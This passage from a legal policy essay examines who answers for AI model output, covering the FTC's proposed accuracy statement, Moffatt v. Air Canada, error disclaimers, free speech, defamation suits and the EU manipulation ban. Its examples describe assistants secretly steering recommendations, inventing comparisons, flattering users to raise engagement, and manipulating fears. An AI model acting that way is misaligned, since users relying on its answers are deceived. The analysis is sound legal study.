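In the labeled ad, (C) is ordinary puffery again, because the groomer knows it comes from the seller and can ignore it as easily as a slogan on a billboard. If the groomer clicks and a Sponsored Agent says PawBook is the best app "for a business like yours", they can still identify the seller, but the claim now implies that PawBook meets the needs they described.

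A "Sponsored" label inside the advice is a weaker remedy because it discloses the payment but not which drawbacks the assistant left out or which rivals it described too unfavorably. *Just Ask for a Table* found that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. The groomer could ask for one that lists each app's price, whether it takes deposits and where the information came from. They would still have to check the sources, because an assistant that invented one comparison could also invent the table.

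## Who answers for what a model says

If the dog groomer signs a lease or buys the wrong booking app on an assistant's advice, they can't recover the loss from the assistant, which has no money and no legal existence. They have to show that a company is responsible for the advice, which is easiest when the company that runs the chatbot also sells the product.

### A business and its own chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada later refused his application because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

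Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies, and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

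Moffatt sued for negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show carelessness, reliance and loss. The FTC wouldn't have to show any of these. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Moffatt's conversation with the chatbot took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked. If a chatbot on PawBook's website wrongly says that the app takes deposits, PawBook's maker can't avoid responsibility by blaming the chatbot.

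### From an airline to a general assistant

A general assistant mostly talks about things its maker doesn't sell. If it invents a deposit feature for PawBook, its maker may gain nothing from the mistake. Consumer law could still apply to the maker, because of either the answer or the maker's marketing.

Treating an answer as the company's own statement works best when the answer describes the service the assistant is providing. A garage answers for a mechanic's statement that he has checked the brakes, and it is hard to see why an AI company shouldn't answer for an assistant's statement that it has compared PawBook's prices with three rivals. The approach works less well for an answer about Roman history, because it would make the company answerable for every false sentence on every subject.

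The alternative is to compare the answers with what the company promised about the assistant. The marketing is then the deceptive statement, and the answers are evidence against it, as the test results were in the Workado detector case. The FTC took this approach in its proposed statement on the "suppression of accuracy".

### The FTC's argument

The FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on the proposal, which it released on July 1, 2026. President Trump had ordered a statement the previous December, as part of an effort to limit state AI laws. The FTC's argument runs roughly as follows:

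1. AI companies present their systems, openly or by implication, as giving the best answers they can within technical and resource limits.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect a system to aim for accuracy and for whatever they asked it to do.
3. A company that secretly steers answers toward another aim defeats that expectation.
4. The difference is material, because consumers rely on the answers.
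5. Secret steering is therefore likely to be a deceptive practice.

The FTC bases the first step on marketing. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the FTC cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC's main example of steering is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". The law firm Steptoe explains that the company's motive wouldn't matter, whether it was acting on its own views, responding to public pressure or trying to obey a state law.

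The proposal has two limits. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that mistakes caused by technological limitations would not raise a legal problem by themselves, although misrepresenting how often they happen could. This exemption would not protect a company that advertised one error in a hundred answers when the real figure was one in ten. A company could also pursue another aim if it disclosed that aim prominently and persistently enough to change what users expect, which a sentence in the terms of service probably wouldn't do.

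The FTC also suggests that federal law may override state laws that push companies into undisclosed steering, and it names Colorado's AI act. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, uses the FTC's own reasoning to argue that a company could comply with both laws by adjusting its system to satisfy Colorado and telling users that it had done so. That seems right, and it makes preemption, which the president asked for, the weakest part of the proposal.

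At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would only state how the agency intends to apply existing law. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, points out that the agency would need a formal rulemaking to impose binding duties.

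FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer protection issue, and so a matter for the FTC, because people rely on these systems for financial, legal and medical help. Sayyed criticizes much of the proposal but endorses parts of it, including the exemption for technical errors and the principles that AI companies have no immunity from the FTC Act and that a good motive is no defense. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), who opposes the proposal along with counterparts from other states, also agrees that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements and that the companies may have to answer for them.

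The disagreement is mostly about how much the companies have promised, and who decides what an accurate answer is.

### A promise or a slogan

Sayyed regards "Meet your thinking partner", "Like an expert in your pocket" and "truth-seeking AI companion" as puffery. He objects that the FTC has treated a mix of slogans as one promise by a whole industry. In his view, the agency would need outside evidence of what consumers understood, separately for each company and each claim. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) also thinks "truth-seeking" is probably puffery unless it comes with a more specific assurance.

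The slogans aren't equally vague, though. "Thinking partner" conveys almost nothing about accuracy. "Like an expert in your pocket" is a comparison, like "robot lawyer", and its meaning would depend on the claims around it. "Truth-seeking" is vague about results but more specific about purpose. If a company secretly trained a model to avoid certain truths, the model would not be truth-seeking, however well it scored on tests. A court could therefore treat the phrase as puffery about the quality of the answers and still ask whether the company tried to build what it described. The company's training records would be good evidence of whether it did.

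Companies that promise little are harder to charge with deception. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) describes the FTC's *International Harvester* case, in which hot fuel could spurt out of a machine. The agency's staff argued that offering a product for sale implies that it is reasonably safe, so keeping quiet about the danger was deceptive. The commissioners rejected this argument because a theory that treats pure silence as deception would have almost no limit. They instead held that the practice was unfair because of the injuries it caused.

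A case that relied only on what people generally expect from AI would have the same weakness. A case against a company that advertises accuracy would be stronger, because the company has made a claim of its own. The FTC's theory therefore fits xAI's advertising better than it would fit a company that sold model access with only technical documentation.

### What an error notice corrects

AI companies warn users about mistakes. ICLE collected notices from six providers and concluded that a reasonable user has little basis for expecting perfect accuracy or complete neutrality. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%". Anthropic warns in its terms that answers may contain material inaccuracies even if they appear accurate, and that users shouldn't rely on them without independently confirming them. Google tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal, financial or other professional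 advice.

These notices answer a claim that the FTC didn't make. The agency accepts that the systems only strive for accuracy. A weather forecaster who says that forecasts can be wrong hasn't told anyone that she makes them sunnier to please the tourist board. Her warning may even make the problem harder to notice, because listeners will assume that her mistakes are accidents. What an error notice can correct depends on what the user believes:

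| What the user believes | Whether "answers may contain errors" corrects it |
|---|---|
| "Everything it tells me is true." | Yes, if the user reads and remembers it |
| "It's right 98% of the time." | No, because it gives no error rate |
| "It's trying to give me an accurate answer." | No, because honest attempts also contain errors |
| "It made the price comparison it described." | Hardly, because people don't expect a report of work to be invented |

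A notice that tells people to confirm everything is also odd. If the groomer followed Anthropic's instruction, they would have to redo any price comparison Claude made for them, which is the work they wanted to avoid by asking. A company that advertises an assistant for such tasks encourages the reliance its terms discourage, and terms that contradict the main message carry little weight under the ordinary law of disclaimers.

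Few people seem to follow these instructions. The FTC cites a finding, attributed to Anthropic, that consumers accept answers without fact-checking "over 90% of the time". But the headline of the Forbes column it relies on refers to 91% of *users*, which is a share of people rather than of answers. Everybody might check one answer in ten, or a tenth of users might check all of them. More importantly, Sayyed points out that the figure may show reliance but doesn't show what people think a company trained its system to do. Someone who skips the check may trust the assistant's motives or may not care much about the answer.

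The FTC could find out with a survey. It would need to ask users what they think the assistant is trying to do, not whether they think it makes mistakes.

### What an undistorted answer would be

The FTC can't call an answer distorted without some idea of what the answer would have been otherwise. The Massachusetts Attorney General argues that no neutral version exists, because companies always shape answers when they choose training data, fine-tune a model and train it on feedback. Some of that shaping corrects biases in the data or prevents the model from helping people build weapons.

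The FTC accepts that systems balance accuracy against aims such as brevity and clarity, and that consumers often expect this. Sayyed replies that the FTC must then explain which undisclosed aims are deceptive. He finds that its examples of wrongful steering all lean the same way politically, and that it exempts cybersecurity limits and some refusals without analyzing them as possible deception. A user who gets an unexpected refusal has also been steered away from what they wanted. Users may well expect refusals more than political slant, but the FTC would have to show that too.

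Sayyed would limit the theory to verifiable matters, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. He would leave out the quality of advice about a marriage, where many answers are defensible. His version would cover the invented price comparison without requiring the FTC to decide which booking app is best.

An investigator can also sometimes verify a company's aim without being able to verify the quality of the answer. If a company instructs its assistant to recommend PawBook whatever the user needs, an investigator can read the instruction without ranking any apps. If the FTC suspected that a model's account of history was slanted, it would have a much harder case to make unless it found documents showing what the developer intended.

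### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what the government can do about false statements, but it gives misleading advertising little protection. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long policed commercial speech, which courts define as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. A model's answer about Roman history, for example, doesn't fit that definition. TechFreedom objects that the draft doesn't explain how the Constitution would let the FTC use its power over deception to regulate what models say.

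Outside advertising, the First Amendment can protect even a deliberate falsehood. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled for a man who had falsely claimed at a public meeting that he held the Congressional Medal of Honor. ICLE argues that chatbots' answers deserve full protection because companies exercise editorial judgment when they choose training material and set policies for a model. It compares the answers to search results, which one federal court treated as opinions about the significance of web pages. It also argues that users have their own right to receive the answers.

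In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) see the main danger as a government that makes itself "the arbiter of truth". They write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organization, says that some uses of AI models are protected speech or editorial activity and others are not, a distinction that ICLE mostly doesn't make.

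The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether a choice made by a language model counts as the expression of a human being with First Amendment rights. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the question in a 2024 case about social media but didn't answer it.

Moriarty thinks the proposal is less threatening than it sounds. He reads its legal analysis as applying to what companies claim about their models, not to what the models say. On this reading, a company may build a chatbot with a political slant as long as it doesn't state or imply that the chatbot has none. That avoids a direct ban on opinions, but to prove that a model distorts history, the FTC may still have to tell a court what the accurate history is. A secret payment from an advertiser for a recommendation is easier to prove because the FTC needs only the contract.

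The FTC has therefore chosen an example with a high constitutional risk, much higher than in a case about an invented price comparison. Similarly, Air Canada would not have succeeded by arguing that the refund deadline its chatbot gave was an editorial judgment.

The required disclosure could also raise legal problems. Sayyed explains that the government can make sellers disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, but can't make them take its side on a contested issue. A required notice saying "This assistant favors our advertising partners" would probably be acceptable if it were true, but one saying "This assistant puts ideology before accuracy" would be much harder to defend.

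### Training for flattery or engagement

The five-step argument doesn't depend on politics. Moriarty lists other expectations it could apply to, such as that product recommendations serve the user rather than a paying advertiser. He doesn't list flattery, but the argument seems to fit flattery at least as well.

Suppose a company advertises candid advice and trains its assistant partly on users' approval. It finds in testing that a new version praises nearly every business plan, but releases it anyway because people come back more often. Users expect an assessment of their plans, while the company has knowingly accepted a bias toward answers that bring them back and hasn't told anyone. That difference is material if it affects whether people pay for the assistant or rely on its advice. A commercial motive shouldn't excuse the company any more than a political one would.

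The company's best defense is the exemption for technical limits. Sycophancy is partly a side effect of training, and developers don't know how to remove all of it. How well the defense works should depend on what the company knew and chose:

| What the developer did | Technical limit or steering? |
|---|---|
| Tested for flattery and reduced it as far as it could | Mostly a technical limit |
| Trained on approval and never tested for flattery | Unclear, since it could have tested |
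| Had a less flattering version ready but released the other one to increase use | Steering |
| Rewarded the model for longer conversations, whatever their value to the user | Steering |

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is nearest to the second row, because the company's tests before release didn't measure sycophancy. The same release would be harder to excuse a year later, since an exemption for technical limits should shrink as the technology improves. The Massachusetts Attorney General makes a similar point about hallucinations, warning that they may eventually become avoidable and would then result from developers' design choices.

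A company could also argue that users want a friendly assistant and know that friendliness affects its answers. Most people probably do expect courtesy, but a groomer who asks what is wrong with a plan might not expect a courteous assistant to hide a loss of $800 a month. A survey could test this. Arguing that "brilliant" is a matter of opinion wouldn't help the company much either, because the dispute would be over what it trained the assistant to do, which its own records could show.

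Free-speech objections to a rule about undisclosed flattery are weaker than they are in the FTC's example. The rule favors no political viewpoint, and a notice such as "We train this assistant partly on users' ratings, which can make it too agreeable" is a plain statement of fact.

However, a company could post that notice without changing the assistant. The FTC's theory concerns the gap between what users expect and what they get, and a company can close that gap by lowering expectations. The groomer would have a reason to distrust the word "brilliant" but still wouldn't know whether the plan was any good. In the experiment with sponsored books, most shoppers who saw labels still chose a sponsored book.

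ICLE would rely more on competition, since users can leave a chatbot that gives them bad answers. It notes that Google quickly revised a chatbot after the public criticized its false, ideologically charged outputs. Competition works when outsiders can see the mistake, but it may make flattery worse, because people tend to rate flattering answers higher and may never learn what a franker assistant would have told them.

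Moriarty doubts that the current FTC will pursue AI companies aggressively, but he thinks it has set out an approach that later commissioners could follow.

### When the falsehood is about somebody else

A false answer can also hurt a person who never used the chatbot. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. The journalist soon found that this was untrue and didn't publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025 without a trial.

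The court concluded that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the accusation in ChatGPT's answer as fact. The journalist had received a reply that ChatGPT couldn't open the link to the lawsuit, had seen warnings that it made mistakes, and had other material that contradicted the summary. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been at fault in the way defamation law requires, and Walters had no damages to recover.

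An error notice therefore helped OpenAI, but the ruling doesn't easily apply to consumer protection. The court considered a single reader, who was experienced, had good reason to be suspicious and wasn't fooled. The FTC would consider reasonable consumers, many of whom can't compare the answer with the original document.

The parties in *Starbuck v. Google* also dispute whether anyone believed the output. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued in Delaware in October 2025, alleging that Google's AI models had produced false and damaging statements about him. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he hadn't identified anyone misled by the statements. That is a reasonable demand in a dispute about one person's reputation, but the FTC wouldn't have to identify anyone who was misled.

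Both kinds of claim could arise from one conversation. Suppose the assistant falsely tells the groomer that a rival to PawBook sells its customers' data. The groomer loses the chance to choose a better app, and the rival loses a sale and some of its reputation. If the groomer believed the accusation, the rival would have the evidence that Walters lacked. But it would first have to learn about the conversation, which only the groomer and the AI company can see.

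### The European ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

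This ban applies to what a system does to people, so a company that never advertised accuracy could still violate it. A disclosure wouldn't automatically make the system lawful, though it could help show that people were able to make an informed decision. Because the ban protects any "person", it would cover the groomer even if the EU's consumer directive doesn't.

The ban requires significant harm, which makes it much narrower than the American test for deception. If flattery leads the groomer to pay for a few months of an unnecessary app, the harm is probably too small, but it could easily be large enough if they borrow $30,000 against their house for a plan that can't break even. The regulator would still have to show that the assistant's technique was purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The word "purposefully" suggests that an accidental falsehood doesn't qualify, even though the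 ban covers harmful effects that the company didn't want.

The Act's introductory text also says that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Ordinary puffery therefore remains lawful when an AI system produces it. An assistant trained to find out what a user fears and use that fear to sell them a loan would be much more likely to fall under the ban.
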